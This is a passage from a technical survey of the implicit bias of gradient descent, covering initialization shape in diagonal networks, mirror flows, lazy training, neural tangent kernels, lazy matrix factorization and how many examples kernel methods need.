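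The layers can also start at different sizes. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, studied the two-layer model $\beta = u_+\circ v_+ - u_-\circ v_-$, in which both terms start with the same values, $u_0$ in one layer and $v_0$ in the other. The sum $u_+ + v_+$ grows exponentially and the difference $u_+ - v_+$ shrinks at the same rate, with the reverse for the other pair. Combining them gives

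$$\beta = (u_0^2 + v_0^2)\sinh(X^\top\nu)$$

for a suitable ν. This is the earlier formula with $\alpha^2$ replaced by $\tfrac12(u_0^2+v_0^2)$, the average of the squared weights. The product $u_0v_0$ doesn't appear in it.

The product of the two layers can therefore be small at the start even when one layer is not. If both layers start at 0.001, the flow for $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ ends at (0.001, 0.9995). If one starts at 1 and the other at $10^{-6}$, the product is the same, but the flow ends near (0.38, 0.81), almost the ℓ2 answer. Azulay and colleagues found that an imbalance between the layers kept the test error high in the sparse regression task, even at very small products. They conclude that a model learns best from a balanced start, which agrees with the earlier scalar example $u = ab$.

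### When such a function exists

The argument for $Q_\alpha$ is a case of a general principle. Suppose that the learned vector is $\beta = G(\theta)$ for some trainable weights θ, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $G$. By the chain rule, gradient flow on θ moves β according to

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -JJ^\top\,\nabla L(\beta).$$

If $JJ^\top$ is always the inverse of the Hessian of some convex function $R$ at the current $\beta$, then $\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\beta) = -\nabla L(\beta)$, which is a mirror flow with potential $R$. In linear regression, $\nabla L$ always lies in the span of the rows of $X$, so the total change in $\nabla R(\beta)$ does too, and the convexity argument above applies. If the flow starts at the minimum of $R$, it ends at the fit with the smallest $R$. From any other start, it ends at the fit that minimizes $R$ minus its tangent plane at the starting point.

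In the diagonal network, $JJ^\top$ has the diagonal entries $4(u_i^2 + v_i^2)$. The product $u_iv_i$ stays equal to $\alpha^2$ throughout training, so these entries equal $4\sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}$. The factor 4 changes only the speed. Without it, each entry is one over the second derivative of $Q_\alpha$ with respect to $\beta_i$. The starting size $\alpha$ therefore enters the potential through the constant product $u_iv_i$.

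Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, showed when gradient flow on the weights is a mirror flow. They call a parametrization $G$ commuting if following the gradient of one entry of $G$ for some time, and then the gradient of another, leads to the same θ in either order. Under some regularity conditions, every gradient flow with a commuting parametrization is a mirror flow whose potential depends only on $G$ and the starting weights, not on the loss or the data. The diagonal network's parametrization is commuting because each entry of β has its own weights. For quadratic parametrizations such as $u^2 - v^2$, they also proved that the flow converges, which Woodworth and colleagues had assumed. Conversely, every mirror flow of this kind comes from gradient flow on some commuting parametrization.

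Matrix factorization is not a commuting parametrization. With $W = UU^\top$, increasing $W_{11}$ and then $W_{12}$ gives a different matrix from increasing them in the reverse order, which is also what stopped the proof of the nuclear norm conjecture. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that for some starting weights and some time-varying loss, no mirror flow can reproduce the path of the factorized model.

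Mirror descent on matrices can still use the matrix version of $Q_\alpha$, with singular values in place of the entries of β. Wu and Rebeschini prove that mirror descent with this potential, started at zero, minimizes a quantity that moves from the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm as the scale parameter grows. Their result holds for any measurements that some matrix fits exactly. Gradient descent on $UU^\top - VV^\top$ approximates this algorithm to first order in the step size when the measurement matrices are symmetric and commute. This approximation is not available for other measurements.

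### Changing the speed of the flow

Some models that aren't mirror flows become mirror flows if one lets time run at a varying speed. A change of speed alters when the flow reaches each point but not which points it visits, so the endpoint stays the same. Azulay and colleagues introduced this method for a fully connected linear network with one output, $\beta = Aw$, where $A$ is a matrix and $w$ a vector. From a balanced start, with $A^\top A = ww^\top$, its flow is

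$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\left(\|\beta\|\, I + \frac{\beta\beta^\top}{\|\beta\|}\right)\nabla L(\beta),$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ℓ2 norm. No potential has second derivatives that match this matrix. After dividing the matrix by $\|\beta\|^{1/2}$, one does, namely $\tfrac23\|\beta\|^{3/2}$. Among the fits, the flow from $\beta_0$ therefore ends at the $z$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac23\|z\|^{3/2} - \frac{\langle\beta_0, z\rangle}{\|\beta_0\|^{1/2}} .$$

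As the starting weights shrink, the second term vanishes and the limit is the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Small starting weights therefore lead to an ℓ2 preference in this network and an ℓ1 preference in the diagonal one. This difference is consistent with the earlier results on matrices. With one output, the network's product is a matrix with a single row, which has at most one nonzero singular value, so its nuclear norm equals its ℓ2 norm. Every fit also has rank at most one, so a preference for low rank does not favor any of them over the others.

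Azulay and colleagues assumed that the flow converges to a fit. In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) prove that it does for any convex loss that attains its minimum and has a well-behaved gradient. Because the second derivatives of $\|\beta\|^{3/2}$ blow up at zero, their proof requires $\beta_0$ to have a lower loss than zero does. The loss never rises, so the path then stays away from zero, and the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

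They also give the endpoint explicitly for linear regression. Let $\beta_*$ be the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and let $P\beta_0$ be the projection of the starting β onto the directions $n$ with $Xn = 0$, which do not affect the predictions on the training data. Gradient flow directly on β ends at $\beta_* + P\beta_0$. The network ends at $\beta_* + c\,P\beta_0$, where $c$ is the square root of the final length of β divided by its starting length. For example, with $\beta_0 = (0.01, 0)$ and the observation $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, gradient flow on β ends at (0.408, 0.796). The network has $c \approx 9.5$ and ends at (0.476, 0.762), so the start shifts its endpoint about 9.5 times as much. As the starting β shrinks, its effect on the network's endpoint shrinks only as the square root of its length.

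The method also covers weight normalization, a common technique that trains the length and direction of a weight vector separately. But the method requires a single speed factor for the whole model. Azulay and colleagues found that each hidden unit of an unbalanced network needs a different factor, so for networks with several hidden units they derived the endpoint only for strictly balanced starting weights or in the limit as the starting weights go to zero.

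## How lazy training works

The diagonal network from the previous section trains lazily when its starting weights are large. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" and showed that it can occur in almost any differentiable model.

Let $h(w)$ be the list of a model's outputs on the training examples when its weights are $w$. Let $w_0$ be the starting weights and $Dh(w_0)$ the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The linearized model is

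$$\bar h(w) = h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)(w - w_0).$$

Gradient descent always starts along nearly the same path on a model as on its linearized version. Training is lazy if the two paths stay close until training stops.

### An expansion around the starting weights

The linear approximation is an expansion around the starting weights and not around a solution. People confuse the two because, in lazy training, a zero-loss solution happens to lie close to the start. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, explain when this happens. Let $\Phi = Dh(w_0)$, and let $\Phi^+$ be its pseudoinverse, which turns a desired change in the outputs into the shortest step that would produce it if the model were linear. After the step $\Phi^+(y - h(w_0))$ the real model misses the targets $y$ by an amount proportional to the square of the step's length. A small correction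 to the step can cancel the miss if

$$L\,\|\Phi^+(y - h(w_0))\|\,\|\Phi^+\| \leq \tfrac14,$$

where $L$ measures how fast $Dh$ changes as the weights move. An exact fit then exists at most twice as far from the start as the linearized one.

As in least squares, gradient flow on the linearized model ends at the solution nearest to $w_0$, but the step sizes affect how distance is measured. If the step size for one group of weights is $s$ times that for the other, the flow ends at the solution that minimizes $\|b_1\|^2 + \|b_2\|^2/s$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the changes in the slow and the fast group.

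The linear equation $dU/dt = QU$, which describes low-rank learning near $U = 0$, approximates the motion of the weights, not the model. The first derivative of the model $UU^\top$ is zero at $U = 0$, so the model linearized there is constant and can't learn anything. The equation also becomes inaccurate before the model fits the data, while the linear approximation in lazy training stays accurate until the data are fit.

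### The criterion

Chizat and colleagues derive a test for laziness from a single small step of gradient descent. A step of size $\eta$ on the loss $F(w)$ lowers the loss by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2/F$. It changes the derivative matrix by a fraction of at most $\eta\|\nabla F\|\,\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|$, where $D^2h$ holds the second derivatives of the outputs. Training is lazy when the loss falls a lot while $Dh$ hardly changes, which requires

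$$\frac{\|\nabla F\|}{F} \gg \frac{\|D^2h\|}{\|Dh\|}.$$

For squared error, $F = \tfrac12\|h - y\|^2$, the gradient is $Dh^\top(h-y)$, and its length is roughly $\|Dh\|\,\|h-y\|$. Substituting this and dropping a factor of 2 gives

$$\kappa_h(w_0) = \|h(w_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1 .$$

A small $\kappa_h$ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary.

The smallest factorized model, $h = uv$ with target 1, shows both regimes. At the starting point $(u, v) = (u_0, 0)$, the output is 0, so the error is 1. The first derivatives there are $(v, u) = (0, u_0)$, with length $u_0$, and the matrix of second derivatives has norm 1, so $\kappa_h = 1/u_0^2$. Gradient flow preserves $u^2 - v^2 = u_0^2$ and ends where $uv = 1$, and these two equations determine the endpoint. Gradient flow on the linearized model $\bar h = u_0v$ leaves $u$ fixed and ends at $v = 1/u_0$.

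| | $u_0 = 10$ | $u_0 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_h$ | 0.01 | 100 |
| Endpoint of gradient flow | (10.0005, 0.1) | (1.0025, 0.9975) |
| Endpoint of the linearized model | (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) |
| $\lVert Dh\rVert^2 = u^2 + v^2$, start and end | 100 and 100.02 | 0.01 and 2.00 |

When $u_0 = 10$, the weight $u$ acts as a fixed multiplier and only $v$ learns, as in linear regression. When $u_0 = 0.1$, the flow starts near the saddle at the origin, and both weights grow to about 1. The linearized model would instead leave $u$ at 0.1 and move $v$ to 10. The condition of Misiakiewicz and Montanari, with $L = 1$ and $\|\Phi^+\| = 1/u_0$, guarantees a fit near the initialization for every $u_0 \geq 2$.

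### What a large output scale does

Multiplying a model's output by a large number makes training lazy. Chizat and colleagues train $\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the output scale, on the loss $F_\lambda(w) = R(\lambda h(w))/\lambda^2$. Here $R$ is the loss as a function of the outputs. Dividing by $\lambda^2$ doesn't change which weights are best, and it keeps the speed at which the outputs change roughly independent of $\lambda$. For squared error the criterion becomes

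$$\kappa_{\lambda h}(w_0) = \frac1\lambda\,\|\lambda h(w_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}.$$

If the starting output $h(w_0)$ is zero, $\kappa$ falls as $1/\lambda$. Otherwise the starting error grows with $\lambda$, and $\kappa$ levels off at a positive value. Training $h(w) - h(w_0)$ makes the starting output zero, as does pairing every unit with a copy of opposite sign.

The general theorem assumes that $h(w_0) = 0$, that $Dh$ is locally Lipschitz in the weights, and that $R$ has a Lipschitz gradient, but $R$ need not be convex. Over any fixed training time $T$, the weights move by $O(1/\lambda)$ and stay within $O(1/\lambda^2)$ of the linearized model's weights, and the outputs of the two models differ by $O(1/\lambda)$. To prove the first bound, note that gradient flow lowers the loss at rate $\|\nabla F_\lambda\|^2$, so the integral of this rate over time is at most the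 starting loss, $R(0)/\lambda^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights therefore travel a distance of at most $\sqrt{T\,R(0)}/\lambda$. For example, when gradient flow fits $100\,uv$ to the target 1 starting from $(u, v) = (1, 0)$, the weights end near $(1.00005, 0.01)$, while with $1000\,uv$, $v$ ends near 0.001.

The constants in this theorem can grow exponentially with $T$. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a bound that grows only as $K^2$, where $K$ counts gradient steps of a natural size. The relative difference between the two models' outputs is at most about $K^2\kappa$. This bound can be loose. For $uv$ started at $u_0 = 10$, it is about 0.085 at $K = 3$, when the error has fallen to 6% of its starting value, but the actual difference is below 0.0001.

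Two further theorems follow training all the way to convergence, for losses that are strongly convex in the outputs. The first concerns overparametrized models, in which a small change of the weights can produce any small change of the outputs. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of $Dh(w_0)^\top$, which must be positive, and define

$$C_0 = \frac{\sigma^3}{32\,\|Dh(w_0)\|\,\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)},$$

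where $\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)$ bounds how fast $Dh$ changes. If $\|h(w_0)\| \leq C_0$ and $\lambda > \|y\|/C_0$, the error under squared loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\sigma^2t/4}$. If also $h(w_0) = 0$, the weights stay within $O(1/\lambda)$ of their starting values for all time. In the $uv$ example with $\lambda = 1$, $C_0$ is $u_0^2/32$, so the theorem applies once $u_0$ exceeds 5.7. From $u_0 = 10$ it guarantees that the error shrinks at rate 25, and the true rate is 100.

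The other theorem does not assume overparametrization. If $h(w_0) = 0$ and the rank of $Dh$ is constant near $w_0$, then for large enough $\lambda$ gradient flow converges exponentially fast to a local minimum. This minimum may not be global, because the linearized model may be too small to fit the data and the weights stay too close to $w_0$ to reach a better one. Lazy training therefore doesn't require many parameters, although a lazy model needs enough of them to reach zero loss.

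In a network whose output is a product of $q$ layers of weights, multiplying all the starting weights by a constant $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$. Large starting weights therefore have the same effect as a large output scale, provided the starting output stays bounded. This is why $\kappa_h$ falls as $1/u_0^2$ for the two-factor model $uv$.

### Scale and width

Chizat and colleagues argue that lazy behaviour is caused by a scaling choice implicit in the usual setup. Researchers first found the behaviour in very wide neural networks, and many attributed it to width. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, whose output is $c$ times the sum of the neurons' outputs. The neurons start with independent random weights and have mean output zero.

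- The random signs mostly cancel, so the starting output has size about $\sqrt m\,c$.
- Each neuron contributes about $c^2$ to $\|Dh\|^2$, for a total of about $mc^2$.
- The second derivatives link only weights within the same neuron, so $\|D^2h\|$ has size about $c$ and does not add up over neurons.

Putting these into the criterion, with targets of size 1, gives

$$\kappa_h \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{mc}.$$

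With $c = 1/\sqrt m$, both terms vanish as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With $c = 1/m$, the second term stays at 1 however wide the network is. The infinitely wide network then follows a nonlinear equation known as the mean-field limit, in which neurons move substantially. To change the network's output by 1, each of the $m$ neurons must change its own output by about $1/(mc)$. With 10,000 neurons, this is 0.01 for $c = 1/\sqrt m$ and 1 for $c = 1/m$.

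Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, argue that rescaling does not explain why wide networks are nearly linear. They write $\kappa_h$ as the product of the starting error $\|h(w_0) - y\|$ and the ratio $\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|^2$. A large $\lambda$ with zero starting output makes the starting error small relative to the scale of the model, which is equivalent to training the original model on targets $y/\lambda$ close to zero. Standard wide networks have an ordinary starting error but a small ratio, because the second derivatives shrink as $1/\sqrt m$ while the gradient stays about the same size. Liu and colleagues prove this for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with a linear output layer, throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the starting weights.

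They also reject the common explanation that the weights hardly move. Each weight changes by about $1/\sqrt m$, but there are so many weights that the total distance stays of order one at every width. This distance can't shrink, because the outputs have to change by a fixed amount and the gradient is bounded. A small change in each weight doesn't guarantee linearity either. Applying a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the output $h$ of a wide network adds the term $\phi''(h)\,\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top$ to the second derivatives, and this term does not shrink with width. The new network is therefore not nearly linear, as the original was, even with the same weights and the same movement. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network also generally destroys the linearity.

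These results correct the explanation based on small parameter movement, but they are consistent with the criterion, which includes second derivatives. They also all use the output factor $1/\sqrt m$. With the factor $1/m$, the ratio is about 1 at any width, so width makes a network lazy only at a particular output scale.

The same choice arises for depth. A residual network adds each layer's result to its input, usually multiplied by a factor $L^{-a}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. *MuCon* (2026) analyzes the effect of $a$ in layers that contain a product of two weight matrices. If the weights change by about $L^{a-1}$, the change in what a layer adds to its input has a part of size $1/L$ that is linear in the weight changes and a quadratic part of size $L^{a-2}$. The ratio of the quadratic part to the linear part, $L^{a-1}$, goes to zero as $L$ grows when $a < 1$ and stays at order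 one when $a = 1$. CompleteP, a recipe for scaling up networks in width and depth, uses $a = 1$ for this reason.

Features can change during training even when every layer is lazy. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes a "lazy-ODE" regime, which Chizat identified for $a$ between ½ and 1. Each layer's weights move by a vanishing amount and each layer becomes linear in its weights, but the changes from $L$ layers, each of size $1/L$, can add up to a substantial change in the hidden activations.

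### The tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the tangent kernel of a network by the inner product of its gradients,

$$K(x, x') = \langle\nabla_w h(w; x),\ \nabla_w h(w; x')\rangle,$$

where $h(w; x)$ is the output for input $x$. A gradient step that raises the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$, by an amount proportional to $K(x, x')$. Under gradient flow on squared error, the vector of training outputs therefore obeys

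$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -H(t)\,(h - y),$$

where $H(t)$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. This equation is exact for any network, but $H$ usually changes as the weights do. In the $uv$ model, $H$ is the single number $u^2 + v^2$. Liu and colleagues point out that the tangent kernel is the same at all weights if and only if the model is linear in its weights, so a fixed kernel and a linear model are the same thing.

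Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks with standard normal weights and a factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ after each layer of width $n$. As the widths go to infinity, one layer after another, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. If the nonlinearity is smooth enough, the kernel also stays at that limit over any fixed training time. In the proof, each hidden activation changes less as width grows, but the activations together change enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning.

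With $H$ fixed, training becomes easy to describe. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks as $e^{-\mu t}$, so the model fits the directions with large eigenvalues first. If $H$ is invertible, the trained network's prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$h_\infty(x) = h_0(x) + k(x)^\top H^{-1}(y - h_0),$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the starting prediction, $h_0$ is the vector of starting predictions on the training set, and $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. This is kernel regression, an older method, applied to the errors that the network starts with.

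A fixed kernel also implies an order of learning, set by the eigenvalues of $H$, which depend on the inputs and starting weights but not the targets. For 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the network should learn the first direction about 42 times as fast as the second. The order is different in a factorized model near zero, where the growth rates depend on the targets.

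Finite networks only approximate this limit. Jacot and colleagues compared networks of depth four with widths 500 and 10,000 after 200 training steps. The narrower network's kernel had grown visibly, while the wider network's kernel had barely changed. In a separate test on the digits, narrower networks deviated more from the predicted straight-line path and converged faster, which Jacot and colleagues thought the growing kernel might explain.

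### Convergence proofs with a nearly fixed kernel

The tangent kernel made it possible to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in some nonlinear networks, even though their loss is not convex. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, which compute $\max(0, w_r^\top x)$, and with its output scaled by $1/\sqrt m$. Only the hidden layer is trained, on $n$ examples with inputs of length 1 and bounded targets. If no two inputs are parallel, the smallest eigenvalue $\mu_0$ of the infinite-width kernel matrix is positive. The proof has three steps.

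1. With enough neurons, the kernel matrix at the start is close to its infinite-width limit, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\tfrac34\mu_0$.
2. For a ReLU network the kernel depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If no neuron's weights have moved by more than order $p\mu_0/n^2$, where $p$ is the allowed probability of failure, few of these patterns have changed and the smallest eigenvalue is still above $\tfrac12\mu_0$.
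3. As long as that is true, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu_0t}$. Each neuron's speed is at most $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the length of the error vector, so its total movement is of order $n/(\sqrt m\,\mu_0)$.

If $m$ is large enough, the movement in step 3 is smaller than step 2 allows, so the weights stay in the region where the argument works. The theorem requires $m$ of order $n^6/(\mu_0^4p^3)$. With 1,000 examples, $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$, far more neurons than any network has. Du and colleagues expected that sharper probability estimates would reduce the required width. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the method to deep networks by bounding a kernel matrix for each layer in turn.

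These proofs require the smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ to stay bounded away from zero, and a nearly fixed kernel is one way to ensure this. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a nonlinear output whose kernel changes substantially during training, and prove that gradient descent still optimizes them. A convergence proof therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is lazy.

### Matrix factorization in the lazy limit

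Laziness removes the preference for low rank. Take the centred model $W = UU^\top - U_0U_0^\top$ with $U_0 = cI$, a multiple of the identity. The product $UU^\top$ equals $W + c^2I$, so the flow equation for the symmetric factorization becomes

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -2c^2\,\nabla f(W) - \left(\nabla f(W)\,W + W\,\nabla f(W)\right).$$

The last two terms make large directions grow faster than small ones, and only these terms remain when $c = 0$. When $c$ is large, the first term dominates, and the flow is gradient descent on the entries of $W$ from zero, apart from a change of speed. It ends at the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm.

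When the top-left entry of a $2\times2$ matrix of ones is hidden, gradient descent started near zero fills it in with almost 1. In the centred model, the hidden entry ends at about $1/(2c^2)$, which is 0.005 for $c = 10$ and tends to zero as $c$ grows. On the MovieLens ratings, this limit would fill every gap with zero, which is a useless fit.

If every entry of a $d\times d$ target $W^*$ is observed, the centred model has $\kappa_h = \|W^*\|_F/(2c^2)$, which goes to zero as $c$ grows. Without centring, the starting output $c^2I$ grows as fast as $\|Dh\|^2$, so $\kappa_h$ approaches $\sqrt d/2$ instead.

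For $W = UV^\top$, the tangent kernel explains why hidden entries barely change in lazy training. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) writes the kernel of a two-layer linear network in terms of its two weight matrices, and Woodworth and colleagues give the version for matrix completion. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be rows of $U$ and $V$. The kernel between entries $(i, j)$ and $(i', j')$ is $\langle u_i, u_{i'}\rangle$ if they share a column, plus $\langle v_j, v_{j'}\rangle$ if they share a row, and zero if they share neither. In a wide random initialization, different rows are nearly perpendicular, so the kernel between a hidden entry and any observed one is close to zero, and fitting the observed entries barely changes the hidden one. Hidden entries can move much only if training turns the rows towards each other, which changes the kernel.

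Using many columns in the factors can make training lazy without any centring, even when the product $UV^\top$ starts small. Suppose $U$ and $V$ have $k$ columns and their entries start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$. The entries of $UV^\top$ then have size $\sigma = \alpha^2\sqrt k$, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. The speed of the flow depends on $UU^\top$ and $VV^\top$, whose diagonal entries are close to $\alpha^2k = \sigma\sqrt k$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for a fixed matrix size and linearly independent measurements, the factorization becomes lazy as $k$ grows if $\sigma\sqrt k$ goes to infinity, even if $\sigma$ goes to zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a million columns, the entries of $UV^\top$ start at about 0.1, while the diagonal entries of $UU^\top$ and $VV^\top$ start at about 100.

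When the measurements commute, the endpoint minimizes the function $Q_\alpha$ of the previous section, applied to the spectrum of the matrix, with $\tfrac12\sigma\sqrt k$ in place of $\alpha^2$. For matrix completion, where the measurements don't commute, Woodworth and colleagues found the same transition, but only in experiments. When $\sigma$ was far below $1/\sqrt k$, the solution had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm and recovered the low-rank target. The product of the factors must therefore start smaller in a wide factorization than in a narrow one for gradient descent to still favor low-rank solutions.

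## Does lazy training explain what neural networks do?

Lazy training makes a hard problem solvable because the model becomes linear in its weights. Gradient descent then brings the loss to zero, and the final predictions are those of kernel regression. Chizat and colleagues doubted that this explains why neural networks work so well. They argued that lazy training leaves a network's features as they were at random initialization, whereas successful networks change their features. If they are right, proofs of convergence and generalization for the lazy regime describe networks that differ from the successful ones.

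For a network with one hidden layer, $h(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle)$ with activation function $\sigma$, the linear approximation has two groups of fixed features. Changing the output weights $a_i$ adds a weighted sum of the neuron outputs $\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle)$, called random features. Changing the input weights $w_i$ adds a weighted sum of the products $\sigma'(\langle w_i, x\rangle)\,x$, called neural tangent features. Both depend nonlinearly on $x$, and with enough neurons their weighted sums can usually approximate any continuous function. A wide lazy network can therefore usually represent the target function even though its features are fixed. The dispute is about how much data it needs to learn that function, and how far real networks are from the lazy regime.

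### The 2019 experiments

Chizat and colleagues first trained small "student" networks on labels produced by a "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons. In one experiment, the teacher labelled 1,000 points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, and a student with 50 neurons learned from these labels, starting from Gaussian weights of variance $\tau^2$. The student's test loss rose with $\tau$ and levelled off at the loss of the linearized model. In a two-dimensional version with 15 points and 20 neurons, students with small and large $\tau$ both fitted the data, but the neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions when $\tau$ was small and barely moved when it was large.

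The student also generalized poorly as its number of neurons $m$ grew when its output was multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$, which makes wide networks lazy. With a factor of $1/m$, its test error stayed close to zero.

They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied its output by a scale λ between 1 and $10^7$ and subtracted the output at initialization, leaving the architecture and data unchanged. As λ grew, test accuracy fell and then levelled off. To check how linear the training was, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training. Finally, they widened VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet sevenfold, and trained both normally and at $\lambda = 10^7$. The table gives the accuracies, along with two published results for methods that learn no features.

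| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| Scattering transform, a fixed wavelet representation | – | 82.3% |

This comparison has a weakness, because the runs ended long before the linearized networks could fit the data. The training column shows that they misclassified about 40% of the pictures they trained on, even though they had far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix span many orders of magnitude. With the largest stable step size, gradient descent needs at least half a million steps to shrink the error along an eigenvector by a factor of 2.7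 if its eigenvalue is a million times smaller than the largest.

The experiment shows that linearizing a standard network gives a model that gradient descent trains badly. It does not show how well the same fixed features would predict if the model were fit completely. Random features reached 84.2%, so fixed features are not generally limited to scores near 60%. Chizat and colleagues left open whether better-designed linearized networks could compete.

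### Kernels built for images

Solving the kernel equations directly instead of running gradient descent avoids the conditioning problem. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the exact tangent kernel of infinitely wide convolutional networks. Their kernel reached 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, 10 points above earlier pure kernel methods and 6 points below the matching finite network trained without extras such as batch normalization.

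Later work narrowed the gap by changing the kernel. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added a pooling operation that imitates the common practice of training on slightly shifted images. With mirrored copies of the images as well, the kernel reached 89%, about the level of the 2012 network AlexNet. This kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains, so the features below that layer are random.

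Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, expanded the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images and reached 91.2%, a record for a pure kernel method as of March 2023. This roughly matches the wide ResNet in the table, which Chizat and colleagues trained with a deliberately simple pipeline. Well-tuned residual networks have exceeded 95% since 2016. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small images, the best kernel accuracy was 44.7%.

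These results weaken the argument that fixed features cannot account for good performance. Adlam and colleagues note that a standard kernel based on the distance between images has an error of around 40% on CIFAR-10, while a kernel from a good convolutional architecture has an error of around 10%. Neither kernel uses learned features, so the improvement comes from an architecture that people chose before training. But someone had to find that architecture, and researchers had tuned these kernels for CIFAR-10. Computing the convolutional kernel for CIFAR-10 also takes about 300 GPU-hours, compared with less than a minute for the distance-based one, and the matrix for five million examples occupies about 100 terabytes.

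### How much a kernel learns from a given number of examples

We cannot tell from experiments on one dataset whether a kernel method performs poorly because its features are fixed or because the kernel was badly chosen. When the inputs have no structure, a theorem by Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari separates the two explanations. The version here follows the lectures of Misiakiewicz and Montanari.

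Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs. Fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian starting weights have such tangent kernels in the infinite-width limit, because the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Any target function splits into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, where the degree-$k$ part is what polynomials of degree $k$ can fit and those of lower degree cannot. There are about $d^k/k!$ linearly independent functions of degree $k$. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic functions.

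1. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the kernel, so the kernel must give the same eigenvalue $\mu_k$ to every function of degree $k$.
2. The eigenvalues, counted once for each function, add up to $K(x,x)$, which has size 1. Each $\mu_k$ is therefore of order $1/d^k$ at most.
3. Kernel regression on $n$ examples multiplies the degree-$k$ part of the target by roughly $n\mu_k/(n\mu_k + \rho)$. Here $\rho$ has size 1 even without any explicit penalty, because the high-degree parts of the kernel act as one.

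The factor in step 3 is close to 1 when $n$ is much larger than $d^k$ and close to 0 when $n$ is much smaller. When $n$ is between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, and well away from both ends, the kernel learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree $\ell$. This theorem holds for kernels whose coefficients are all positive, in the limit of large $d$. It also shows that no other inner-product kernel does better. With 3,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a lazy fully connected network learns the linear part of its target, and with 50,000 it also learns the quadratic part.

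### Finding one relevant direction

The theorem matters most for simple targets, such as $f_*(x) = \varphi(\langle w_*, x\rangle)$, which depends on the input only through the direction $w_*$. If $\varphi$ is not a polynomial, then for every degree, part of the target can't be represented by polynomials of that degree. The kernel's error therefore stays above a positive constant even when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of $d$. This holds even when the target is a single neuron.

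A network with one neuron can learn such a target. Misiakiewicz and Montanari consider the network $\sigma(\langle w, x\rangle)$ with $\sigma = \varphi$, where $\sigma$ is bounded, smooth and strictly increasing. Once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d\log d$, the training loss has a unique minimum, gradient descent converges to it, and the test error exceeds the noise level by at most order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$.

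An increasing σ always has a linear part, and the linear part of the target points along $w_*$. Both models can estimate this direction from roughly $d$ examples. The neuron then needs no more examples to learn the rest of the curve, because its whole output is a function of that direction. The kernel can't use the direction, so to learn the cubic part of the target it has to distinguish one cubic function from 171,600 others that it weights equally.

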